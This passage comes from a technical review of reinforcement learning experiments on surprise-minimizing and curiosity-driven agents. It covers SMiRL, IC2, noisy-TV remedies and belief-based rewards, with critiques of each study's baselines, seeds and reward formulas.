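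Chen's version also differs from SMiRL in what counts as familiar. It fits a mean and standard deviation to each pixel of a 64-by-64 grayscale image, using recent batches of experience that span many episodes. A state can therefore be familiar from earlier episodes, and the reward no longer specifically favors constancy within one episode.

The added surprise reward helped more in BossFight, where scores on new levels were higher throughout testing. In CoinRun it lowered the training scores and left the scores on new levels about the same. The CoinRun agent with the added reward did better on new levels than on the training levels, which Chen takes as a sign of robustness. But the ordinary agent also did better on new levels, scoring 9.37 there against 7.78 on training levels towards the end, so there was no drop in performance on new levels for the surprise reward to correct.

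With a richer density model, based on a neural network that compresses the picture, the agent learned CoinRun's training levels faster but did no better on new ones. Performance was poor whenever the surprise reward dominated the task reward.

The BossFight gain may simply come from rewarding the agent for staying in the game, rather than for making it predictable. Chen's reward uses the same Gaussian formula as SMiRL's reward for the humanoid robots, with pixels in place of joint measurements. Averaged over the stored pictures, the part that favors values close to the mean is always −½ per pixel. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation can't exceed ½, so the average reward is at least $\ln 2-\tfrac12$, or 0.19, per pixel. Because this minimum is positive, the agent earns reward on average for each step it stays in the game, however surprising the game is. With the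 weight Chen used in CoinRun, the minimum is about 0.08 per step, so staying for 127 steps earns as much reward as the coin. With the much smaller weight in BossFight, the minimum is about 0.0008 per step, though the still background there should make the actual reward higher.

A reward for staying alive would help in a game about surviving lasers and could hurt performance in a game that ends when the agent reaches its goal, which fits the results. Comparing the surprise reward with a constant bonus of the same average size would distinguish between the two explanations, and would be worth doing for any surprise minimizer whose reward can be positive.

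### A predator that the agent can't stop

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning agents with eight live mice. The mice crossed an arena with obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them if it got close. A simulated agent faced the same problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each puff of air. It saw the robot only when the robot was in view.

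The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the standard agent in about 80%. The mice waited near the entrance before setting out in 27.7% of runs, which the agent never did in 1,000 runs. Han and colleagues expected that a penalty on surprise would teach the agent to be cautious, so they added one modelled on SMiRL.

The agent took slightly more varied paths through the centre but still didn't wait at the entrance. Han and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which applies equally to every change of state and so also discourages moves from danger to safety. They had more success penalizing states where the agent's estimates of the value of different actions vary widely, which happens when the predator comes near. Combined with a method that magnified the memory of being caught, this penalty led the agent to wait in 32.4% of runs.

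The result is weaker evidence against SMiRL than it first appears. Han and colleagues found that estimating how likely each state was took too much computation, so they used the prediction error of a learned model of the environment instead. This is a different quantity, because it can stay low in a constantly changing scene if the model can predict the changes. Their printed formula also has the opposite sign from SMiRL's. It adds $-\log p$ to the reward, which would reward the agent for reaching unlikely states. They describe the term as a penalty, so the sign is probably a mistake, but if the program followed the printed formula, the agent was curious rather than surprise-minimizing.

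Even a correct version of the agent would have had little reason to wait. The robot searches the arena whether or not the mouse moves, and waiting reduces surprise only if it gives the agent a better idea of where the robot is. The agent also can't disable the robot, so this experiment could have shown better avoidance at most.

### Catching butterflies

Butterflies, a small game that Hugessen and colleagues designed, does let the agent remove the disturbance. Butterflies flutter at random over a grid, and the agent catches one by reaching it. Each catch leaves fewer butterflies moving, so catching them is a form of environmental control, and experimenters can measure it by counting catches.

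Furutanpey and Dustdar ran SMiRL on a 10-by-10 version of the butterfly grid in July 2026, with 15 random seeds. SMiRL averaged 2.71 catches per episode. A random walker averaged 2.29, and a policy that ignored the butterflies' positions averaged 2.45, so most of SMiRL's catches could have come from moving about the grid. An agent trained to catch butterflies averaged 4.11. In a maze of the same size, where only the agent moves, SMiRL almost never reached the exit.

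Training lasted only 250,000 steps. Hugessen and colleagues trained their surprise minimizer for 10 million steps, and it learned to catch butterflies on a larger grid. The low result here may therefore reflect slow learning more than a weak incentive.

RND caught more butterflies than SMiRL, at 3.26 per episode. A novelty seeker also has a reason to catch butterflies, because it has seldom seen a grid with few of them left. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe the same incentive in their own agent, which averaged 3.47. The number of catches in this game therefore measures how much an agent changed its environment, but not whether it sought calm or novelty.

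## Experiments: curious agents with and without a source of noise

Curious agents often change their environment while looking for something new, as the RND agent did when it caught butterflies. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), by some of the researchers who developed RND, was the first large test of curiosity without a task. It used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated-physics tasks and two 3D mazes.

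### Playing without a score

The agents' reward was the squared error in predicting features of the next observation. The researchers compared several kinds of features, including raw pixels, the output of a network with fixed random weights, and the inverse-dynamics features of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues. Most results are averages over three runs.

Outside the mazes, the agents received no task reward and no signal that an episode had ended. The missing signal matters because their curiosity reward, a squared error, is never negative, so an agent that knew its rewards stopped at death could collect more just by surviving, as may have happened in Chen's BossFight test. Burda and colleagues point out that a constant reward for staying alive is enough to score well in some games, such as Breakout. Without the signal, the agent's expected reward includes rewards from the next game, so dying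 reduces it only if the restart is less surprising than what the agent was about to see.

The curious agents learned to avoid dying, because playing on was usually less predictable than restarting. Death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, and losing the last life brings back the full wall. A surprise minimizer has the opposite incentive, because it is rewarded for returning to a familiar scene.

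The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games (36 of 48) with inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% with random features. Both shares were about three or four percentage points lower for most of training. Random play is a weak baseline, and an agent whose behaviour was unrelated to the score would beat it in about half the games by luck. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey the curious agents could do worse than random play, and in a few games they seemed to be minimizing the score.

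Pong gives more direct evidence of control. In the ordinary game, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, so the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win. In the two-player version, a single network with two sets of outputs moved both paddles. This made the score meaningless, so the researchers measured episode length instead. The rallies grew longer until they broke the game's emulator, which began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the paddles. The agents' skill had led them to a noisy TV, although nothing suggests they were aiming for it.

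Other environments gave similar results. In a juggling task with one paddle and two balls, the number of bounces rose during training. In Super Mario Bros., agents that trained in 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

The Pong agent controls its environment when it keeps a rally going, because it decides where the ball goes and the ball would otherwise leave play. It probably returns the ball because a long rally is less familiar than a new serve, whereas the Tetris agent in the previous section cleared rows to keep its board the same. If the Pong agent's model learned to predict long rallies perfectly, the reward for them would disappear. The other games provide weaker evidence of control, because defeating a boss may only be a step towards a new level, and a score above random play doesn't show what the agent controlled.

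### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on noise in these games, so they built a maze where that could happen. It has nine rooms, and the agent starts in the one farthest from the goal. The agent can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. In this test, it also received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

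The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. Burda and colleagues show this with learning curves but don't quantify the delay.

The result fits the prediction that inverse-dynamics features fail when the agent causes the noise. But it is only indirect evidence that the television attracted the agent, because the curves show how often the agent reached the goal, not how often it changed the channel. The task reward also gave the agent a reason to leave the television, which an agent driven by curiosity alone would not have had.

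Curious agents can also find noise that nobody added on purpose. In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting what happens next ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't tell whether one more step would take it through. With the same task reward added for both agents, its mean score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND.

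RND escaped this trap, but it often kept interacting with dangerous objects after collecting the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has rarely seen them. The agent becomes skilled at handling the danger but doesn't remove it or get away from it.

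### Noise that is already there and noise that the agent triggers

Some noise is present whatever the agent does, like a flickering wall, though the agent can look away or leave the room. Other noise appears only when the agent takes a particular action, like changing a television channel, and the agent can end it by stopping. A method that copes with the first kind may still fail on the second, so researchers who design remedies have increasingly tested them on both.

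Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, subtract the noise from the reward. Their network predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own errors, $\hat\sigma^2$. For each part of the observation, the reward is

$$(s'-\hat s')^2-\eta\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the estimated noise to remove. They tested it mainly on noise that the agent triggers. In grid mazes with four or six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent then visited far fewer states, while the new agent was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than the new agent without this action and worse with it. The researchers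 suggest that RND got stuck because there were so many different photographs. Each of these tests used five random seeds.

In the two games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set $\eta=2$. Once the variance estimate is accurate, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ therefore gives an average reward of $\sigma^2-2\sigma^2=-\sigma^2$. This negative reward gives the agent a reason to avoid noise, an effect the researchers don't discuss. In the grid mazes, they replaced negative rewards with zero, so noise there brought neither reward nor penalty.

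Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, explain a different approach using a bet on a hidden die. Nobody can predict whether a bet on six will win, but someone who knows the rules can work out the result after seeing the die. In their method, a network summarizes the unpredictable part of each outcome after it happens, and the agent's reward comes from the errors its model still makes when given that summary. A second term in the reward discourages the summary from including anything the agent could have predicted. They added this to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts learned features of future observations.

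They tested it in a maze where the agent sees only a small square around itself and has no task reward. Four blocks stand in the way, with a marker behind each. They counted how many markers the agent touched in 500 steps, averaged over three seeds.

- Without noise, every method reached all four markers.
- When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two markers. RND and the hindsight agent explored the whole maze.
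- When random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, BYOL-Explore and RND both did worse. The hindsight agent took slightly longer to adapt but did just as well in the end.
- When the pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly and RND also did badly. The hindsight agent did as well as without noise.

RND's results show that a method can be robust to one kind of noise but not another. As the theory suggests, RND's predictor can learn the limited set of pictures that moving blocks produce, but not random pixels that almost never repeat.

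### Learning progress in four tests

Hou and colleagues tested their method, learning progress monitoring, which rewards improvement, on both kinds of noise. The first test used pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. A picture of a 0 is always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Under their method, the reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps to reach zero and rewarded the random pairs more for part of that time. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, never stopped rewarding the random pairs more. These results are averages over five runs.

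The next experiment used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 reachable positions and no task reward, and was run with ten seeds. In one version, a wall in the middle room constantly showed random pixels. In another, doing nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using learning progress monitoring visited 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any other method. Across these two versions and a third without noise, they averaged 1,347.6 positions, or 7.6% more than agents using the next best method.

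Those figures imply that it visited about 1,269 positions without noise, slightly fewer than the best method's 1,276. It therefore did 13% better with the noisy wall. Noise shouldn't help an agent explore, so this difference is probably due to chance. If chance can produce a difference of 13%, a lead of 7.6% isn't strong evidence that the method explores better.

The third test, with five seeds, used a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The agent was given an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. With learning progress monitoring, the agent visited 76.5% of the cells when it didn't have the extra control and 67.0% when it did. The share fell from 90.9% to 12.8% with inverse-dynamics curiosity, and from 45.5% to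 28.0% with RND.

The agent rewarded for disagreement between several networks fell from 91.2% without noise to 61.0% with it. It was well ahead of learning progress monitoring without noise and only six points behind with noise. The reported spread for learning progress monitoring was 14.6 points, so five seeds aren't enough to tell which of the two is better in noise. The size of the falls is also hard to interpret, because an agent that set the extra control at random would spend half its time frozen and cover less ground even if noise didn't attract it. The comparison doesn't include a random agent, which would have shown how much of each fall to expect.

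The last test used three Atari games, in which an idle action again replaced the frame with a photograph. The agents also received the game score as a reward. Learning progress monitoring had the best score in four of the six comparisons, and noise changed its scores by less than 5% in either direction. A rival method had the best score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero when noise was added.

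The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues was almost unaffected by noise in their own grid mazes but lost 60% of its coverage in the hill task. Tuning may be part of the reason, since they chose settings for the grid mazes by adding up performance with and without the noise, and found that one setting needed particular care there. A claim that a method handles noise is more convincing when another team has tested it in an environment its designers did not choose.

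### A grid that is half noise

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler test in which the noise is always present. The agent moves on a 30 by 30 grid where every cell shows a 200-bit pattern. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit. Even the best prediction for the right half, ½ for every bit, leaves an error of $\sqrt{200\times\tfrac14}$, or about 7.07.

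The reward is the model's current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns that estimate from the model's error just after each update. A cell's difficulty is easier to learn than its pattern, and the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of 7.07 after 400 steps. The table gives the results after 35,000 steps, averaged over five seeds, with error measured only on the learnable cells.

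| Reward | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| The same, with a lookup table as critic | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Error reduction after one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count bonus | 5.59 | 58.7% |
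| RND, given the pattern of bits | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error showed the noisy-TV problem most clearly. It moved into the random half and stayed there, and its model of the other half was no better than an untrained one. RND did the same when its input was the pattern, but not when its input was the agent's position, because there are only 900 positions to learn. The choice of input therefore mattered more here than the choice to use RND.

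The critic's error is 21% lower than the random walk's. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random walking is a strong baseline on this grid, because there are no obstacles and the agent starts next to the learnable half. It would do much worse in a maze. Even so, four of the curiosity rewards did worse than no reward.

Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the errors. Bhaskara and Wang say the visit count bonus did poorly because of the time it spent among random cells, but the random walk spent even more time there and ended with less than half the error. The order of the visits may matter too, because the model learns from one observation at a time and can forget what it learned earlier.

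The successful agents walked away from the noise. No action on this grid can stop the random cells from changing, so the experiment can test whether agents learn to avoid noise but not whether they learn to control it.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also tests an agent with noise that is always present. The agent uses features learned from how states follow one another in time. On a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region, it eventually visited every state, so the noise didn't trap it permanently. Total coverage can't show whether the noise delayed the agent, though, and the result compares it only with the maximum possible coverage, not with other methods.

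Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, looked for a way to measure learning progress with less computation. They use a pretrained sequence model that adjusts its predictions as its input grows, which avoids retraining a model after every observation. They prove that rewards based on these predictions can't match information gain in general, but can come close to it when an action's result doesn't depend on the current state. Their experiments in this setting produced agents that collected informative data. An off switch falls outside this setting because pressing it changes the results of later actions.

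### What each remedy can handle

The table sorts the methods by the kind of noise. "Held up" means that noise made little difference to the reported measure.

| Method | Noise that is always present | Noise that the agent triggers | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting estimated noise | Its designers tested only digit pairs, without an agent | Held up in its designers' tests, but lost 60% of coverage in the hill task | States visited, game score |
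| Hindsight | Held up with moving blocks and random pixels | Held up | Markers touched, rooms found, game score |
| Learning progress monitoring | Held up with a noisy wall | Held up in the maze and Atari, lost 12% of coverage in the hill task | Positions visited, game score |
| Curiosity-Critic | Learned the predictable half best | No test | Model error |
| RND | Held up with moving blocks, did worse with random pixels | Did badly | All of the above |

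Hindsight has the broadest support because it still worked in one maze with several kinds of noise and no task reward. But the maze results come from three seeds, and the test on ten Atari games used only one seed.

Game scores are the least reliable measure in the table, as the Atari game Bank Heist shows. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters a new maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to keep driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or where the banks would appear. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it explored a much smaller share of the maze. The agent that subtracted noise explored more of the maze but had a lower score.

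Jarrett and colleagues used the same game and measured exploration by the score. The agent that was distracted by the noise scored badly, and the hindsight agent scored far better. Distracted agents therefore scored high in one study and low in the other, so the score alone can't show whether an agent was distracted.

Bank Heist also shows an agent using control unhelpfully. The agent found an action that reliably changes its environment and kept repeating it, because each change produced something it couldn't predict. A curious agent that gets better at controlling its surroundings may make them noisier.

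### The missing off switch

None of these experiments measured whether an agent would switch off a source of noise, and none of the environments allowed it to. The agent could only leave or look away from noise that was always present, and noise that it triggered itself stopped as soon as it did something else. An agent that stops triggering the noise has lost interest in it, which is different from preferring the noise off.

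The closest thing to an off-switch test is a mathematical analysis. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then stays dark. Play mode keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit, which the agent can select with its buttons, and a colour, which is always random. The agent already knows these rules, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

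Viteri and colleagues worked out which choice each reward favors. A reward for prediction error favors keeping the display on for any discount factor below 1. A count-based novelty bonus does too if the agent plans over at least 64 steps. So does empowerment, which is 1 bit when the working display is about to respond and 0 when the display is dark. The buttons affect only the display, so an agent rewarded for having influence over its observations keeps the source of noise running.

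These results describe the best policy for each reward, and no agent was trained. Inspection also both turns off the display and provides useful information, so choosing it wouldn't show that an agent prefers the dark. For example, an agent that values early information gain would choose inspection because the answer immediately gives it 1 bit, even if the display stayed on.

The experiments therefore support the claim that some curious agents can learn to ignore noise, at least in small mazes and games. This claim is narrower than the phrase "noise-robust" may suggest. We still don't know whether such an agent would control the noise if it could, and coverage, model accuracy and game points don't measure this.

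A direct test could start each episode with a noisy screen running, provide a switch that stops and restarts it, and put something learnable in another room. Researchers would compare how long the screen stays off with a curious agent and with a random one. They would count only the time after the curious agent has learned what the switch does, since it might press the switch at first just to find out. In a second version, the screen's flicker could make the learnable thing harder to see.

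In theory, an agent rewarded for prediction error should leave the screen on in both versions. An agent rewarded for exact information gain has a reason to turn the screen off only in the second version, and only until it has learned what it can. An agent that subtracts twice the estimated noise, as in the Mario experiment, should prefer the screen off in both versions whenever it has to be in the same room, even after it has nothing left to learn.

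## Experiments: agents that see only part of their environment

The curiosity experiments gave agents no way to stop the source of unpredictability, but Rhinehart and colleagues provided one in TwoRoom. In this grid, one room is empty and the other contains particles that drift until the agent tags them. The agent sees only the cells near it, so it can avoid seeing the particles by staying in the empty room. It can also watch them or stop them.

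### Why a limited view matters

An agent with a limited view can change what it sees without changing anything else. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot searching unknown ground for an injured person. If its reward is the entropy of its observations, it can get a high reward by swinging its camera around instead of moving forward. A surprise-minimizing robot can get a high reward by keeping its camera on a blank wall.

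For a state $S$ and an observation $O$, the entropies are related by

$$H(S)=H(O)-H(O\mid S)+H(S\mid O).$$

The middle term is noise in the observations, and the last term, $H(S\mid O)$, is the agent's uncertainty about the state after it has seen the observation. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) shows that the first two terms give a lower bound on state entropy. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.) The bound is useful for an agent that seeks varied states and has reliable sensors. But a surprise minimizer needs an upper bound, which the first two terms don't provide because $H(S\mid O)$ can be large. When the agent in the room example faces a card it has already read, $H(O)$ is zero, but the running screen still has 8 bits of entropy.

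Rhinehart and colleagues make a related objection to a proof in the free energy literature that the entropy of observations limits the entropy of hidden states. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one mapping between states and observations, which doesn't exist when part of the environment is out of view.

An agent can keep track of what it doesn't see by maintaining a belief, which is a probability for each state the environment could be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

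$$b'(s)\;\propto\;P(o\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s',a)\,b(s').$$

The sum predicts the next state, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. Suppose a particle jumps to one of four cells at random at every step. While the agent can see the particle, it is certain of the particle's location. When the agent looks away, its belief assigns a probability of ¼ to each cell, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. If the agent then checks one cell and finds it empty, the probability becomes ⅓ for each of the others, and the entropy falls to 1.58 bits.

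### Rewards computed from beliefs

Rhinehart and colleagues call their method IC2, short for intrinsic control via information capture. Computing an exact belief with Bayes' rule requires knowing how the environment works, which the agent doesn't, so a neural network learns an approximate belief from camera images. At each step, the network predicts a hidden code $z$ from the previous code and action, then corrects the prediction using the new image. The code has 16 variables with 16 possible values each. Training favors codes from which the network can reconstruct the images and penalizes large corrections, so the network learns to predict.

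Let $p_t$ be the prediction before the new image, $q_t$ the belief after it, and $\bar q_t$ the average of all beliefs so far in the episode. The researchers compared four rewards:

- **Certainty**, $-H(q_t)$, is high when the agent knows the current state. It penalizes unpredictable changes but not predictable ones.
- **Information gain about the hidden state**, $\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$ in simplified notation, is high when the new image corrects the prediction a lot. An agent can keep earning it by causing chaotic events and watching the results.
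- **Niche creation**, $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log\bar q_t]$, is SMiRL's reward with beliefs in place of observations. It penalizes both uncertain beliefs and changing ones.
- **The IC2 reward**, $-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q_t)$, equals niche creation plus the belief entropy $H(q_t)$. It penalizes changing beliefs but not uncertain ones.

They also tried rewarding the sum of niche creation and information gain. The table lists these rewards for the particle that jumps among four cells, in bits per step, for an agent with exact beliefs after the average belief has settled. SMiRL here uses observations, and an agent that is hiding sees only a blank wall.

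| Reward | Hide from the moving particle | Watch it move | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on observations | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation + information gain | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Only niche creation makes stopping the particle the single best choice. IC2, like SMiRL, rewards hiding as much as stopping the particle. Rhinehart and colleagues added belief entropy to encourage exploration, but it also removes the penalty for never locating the particle.

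Counting the steps before the agent finds the particle breaks the tie in favor of never looking. Suppose the agent spends the first 10 steps of a 100-step episode without seeing the particle, then finds it and stops it at once. Its belief changes abruptly, and because the average belief takes time to catch up, the agent loses about 29 bits of IC2 reward over the episode. An agent that never looks loses none. Niche creation instead favors stopping the particle early, which loses about 49 bits in total, compared with 200 for never looking.

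Zamboni and colleagues address a similar loophole in a curious agent that maximizes the entropy of states drawn from its belief. This agent can raise its reward just by becoming more uncertain, which they call hallucination, so they subtract belief entropy from the reward. IC2 minimizes roughly the quantity that this corrected agent maximizes, so subtracting belief entropy creates a loophole for IC2 by rewarding it for being uncertain.

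### The stabilizing agent needs a curious one

These calculations assume the model includes the particle. If it doesn't, an agent in the empty room is certain, and its belief never changes, so hiding earns zero under every reward in the table. Niche creation then gives the agent no reason to stop the particle rather than hide. Rhinehart and colleagues compare this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door. The demon would have no incentive to gather molecules it did not know existed.

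They therefore trained two policies. The curious policy looks for situations the model predicts badly. Its reward is the disagreement among seven versions of the model, which approximates information gain about the model's parameters. The control policy learns from one of the rewards above. In each round, both policies play 20 episodes, and the model trains on all the experience so far. The control policy learns only from its own episodes, so the curious policy affects it only through the model.

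The control policy thus relies on a separate, curious policy to find out what there is to stabilize. This dependence follows from how the rewards are defined, but the experiments don't measure how much the curious policy contributed. Measuring that would have required training the same control policy with a model built only from its own experience.

A curious policy may also miss the most useful evidence. Viteri and colleagues show that under some information-gain rewards, the best policy collects less informative evidence than the agent could have obtained. They also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out, a strictly more informative policy always has higher total undiscounted information gain. This guarantee doesn't apply to the curious policy in IC2, because its reward is discounted and approximate.

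### What the agents did

The small version of TwoRoom has 5 by 5 cells, two particles and a 3-by-3 view. The large version has 15 by 15 cells, five particles and a 5-by-5 view. OneRoomCapture3D is a large 3D room with a bouncing box that the agent can freeze from close enough. In VizDoom's DefendTheCenter, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena, where it can turn and shoot approaching monsters. Episodes last 100 steps in TwoRoom, 150 in OneRoomCapture3D and 500 in DefendTheCenter.

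The researchers tested each method after 5 million steps of training, with three random seeds and 50 test runs per seed. They compared the belief rewards with SMiRL, empowerment, random actions and an "oracle", which is a script that freezes the nearest object or, in Doom, an agent trained on the game's own reward. Each cell in the table shows how much the agent stopped, then how much it kept in view.

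| Reward | Small TwoRoom: stopped, in view | Large TwoRoom: stopped, in view | Box: captured, in view | Doom: kills, monsters in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95%, 66% | 58%, 46% | 73%, 67% | 28.2, 0.94 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92%, 94% | 67%, 50% | 84%, 88% | 0.0, 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 50%, 46% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 1% | 10.0, 0.75 |
| Certainty | 6%, 1% | 0%, 0% | 29%, 16% | 7.2, 0.92 |
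| Information gain | 0%, 55% | 26%, 23% | 57%, 54% | 0.2, 1.15 |
| SMiRL on observations | 25%, 27% | 11%, 9% | 46%, 20% | 7.6, 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 0%, 46% | 0%, 0% | 49%, 22% | 16.2, 0.86 |
| Random actions | 61%, 28% | 27%, 14% | 54%, 16% | 14.2, 0.90 |
| Oracle | 98%, 91% | 89%, 46% | 95%, 96% | 28.0, 0.80 |

Rhinehart and colleagues conclude from these results that agents minimizing the surprise of their observations hid, agents maximizing information gain about the hidden state watched without interfering, and agents minimizing the entropy of their beliefs over the episode stopped the objects. The random agent is the right comparison for all three claims because it tags particles by accident and stopped 61% of them in the small TwoRoom.

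The evidence that the agent rewarded for information gain learns to watch things rather than control them is strongest in the small TwoRoom and Doom. In the small TwoRoom, it had the particles in view about twice as often as the random agent but stopped none of them. The random agent stopped far more, so the curious agent must have learned not to use the off switch. In Doom, it turned until it found a nearby monster, then swung its view back and forth around the monster and killed almost nothing. In the large TwoRoom and with the box, however, it stopped or captured about as much as the random agent.

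**Hiding.** The published frames show the SMiRL agent staying in the empty room of the small TwoRoom. In every environment, it stopped fewer objects than the random agent. But it kept them in view about as often as the random agent in three of the four environments, and somewhat less often in the large TwoRoom. The figures are therefore clearer evidence that SMiRL failed to control the objects than that it looked away from them. The clearest hiding came from agents trained on two of the belief rewards, certainty and niche creation. The certainty agent kept the particles in view 1% of the time in the small TwoRoom, and the niche creation agent kept the box in view 1% of the time. Neither agent saw a particle in the large TwoRoom.

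An agent with exact beliefs would have no reason to hide under either reward. The model may have lost track of objects that were out of view, or the policies may never have learned how to stop them. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

IC2 was the only reward that clearly beat random actions at stopping objects in all four environments. In Doom, the IC2 agent turned steadily in one direction, shooting monsters as they appeared, and matched the oracle's number of kills. In the box environment, it usually used the freeze action. But agents trained on niche creation, the reward closest to minimizing the entropy of beliefs over the episode, stopped fewer objects than random actions did in every environment. Agents learned control only when the researchers added a bonus to the reward, either belief entropy or information gain.

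The combined reward produced much the behavior that the four-cell example predicts, where watching and stopping earn equal reward. The agent stopped most of the particles in both versions of TwoRoom, but in Doom it only watched. In the experiment with the box, the combined reward had the highest capture rate of any intrinsic reward, because the agent pinned the box near a wall instead of freezing it. The entropy of the box's position was −0.06, compared with −0.96 for IC2 and 0.12 for random actions. Entropy can be negative here because position is continuous. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that a box that still moves a little continues to provide information gain.

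IC2's success is harder to explain, because the example favors hiding. Rhinehart and colleagues say IC2 performs better than niche creation because it explores more. Another possible reason is that the learned belief is an average over five samples of the hidden code. If those samples drift while an object is out of view, the belief keeps changing, and hiding reduces the agent's reward. In either case, the reward formula alone doesn't account for the behavior.

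Rhinehart and colleagues also plotted the rewards over the first 20 steps of selected episodes with the box. The niche creation and IC2 rewards fell as an agent moved in to trap the box against a wall, then rose again once the box was trapped, as the theory predicts.

### Why empowerment didn't stop the objects

The empowerment baseline comes from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. They approximate empowerment by treating the later observation as a linear function of the actions plus noise:

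$$O = G(s)\,A+\eta.$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and a neural network learns the matrix $G(s)$ for each state. The strength of the actions' effects in $G(s)$ determines that state's empowerment. The method can use camera images as well as exact measurements.

Zhao and colleagues designed the method for tasks such as balancing a pendulum upright. When the pendulum is upright, a small push has very different results depending on its direction, so the agent has the most influence where the pendulum is hardest to balance. Seeking influence therefore requires the same behavior as keeping the pendulum steady.

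In TwoRoom they require different behavior. The agent can choose whether to stop a moving particle, but it has no influence over the particle after that. The empowerment agent stopped no particles in either version, though it kept the particles in the small TwoRoom in view 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the random agent. It captured the box slightly less often than the random agent and killed slightly more monsters.

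Empowerment doesn't require an agent to seek out objects either. Belikov points out that an agent with this kind of reward could stay in a fairly small area from which it can reach many states. An open floor in the empty room would be such an area. The poor results may also come partly from the empowerment estimate, which Rhinehart and colleagues did not compare with exact empowerment in these environments.

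### How far the result extends

The 150 test runs for each method are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only three trained agents, and runs from the same agent share its strengths and weaknesses. With the box, the combined reward did noticeably worse in some training runs than in others.

Rhinehart and colleagues built two of the environments because standard benchmarks seldom hide much from the agent. The environments also make control unusually easy. One action stops a particle forever, and the particle darkens so that the agent can see the effect. In Tetris, by contrast, an agent has to keep clearing rows for as long as pieces arrive. A harder test would use objects that start moving again, or that the agent can stop only through several coordinated actions.

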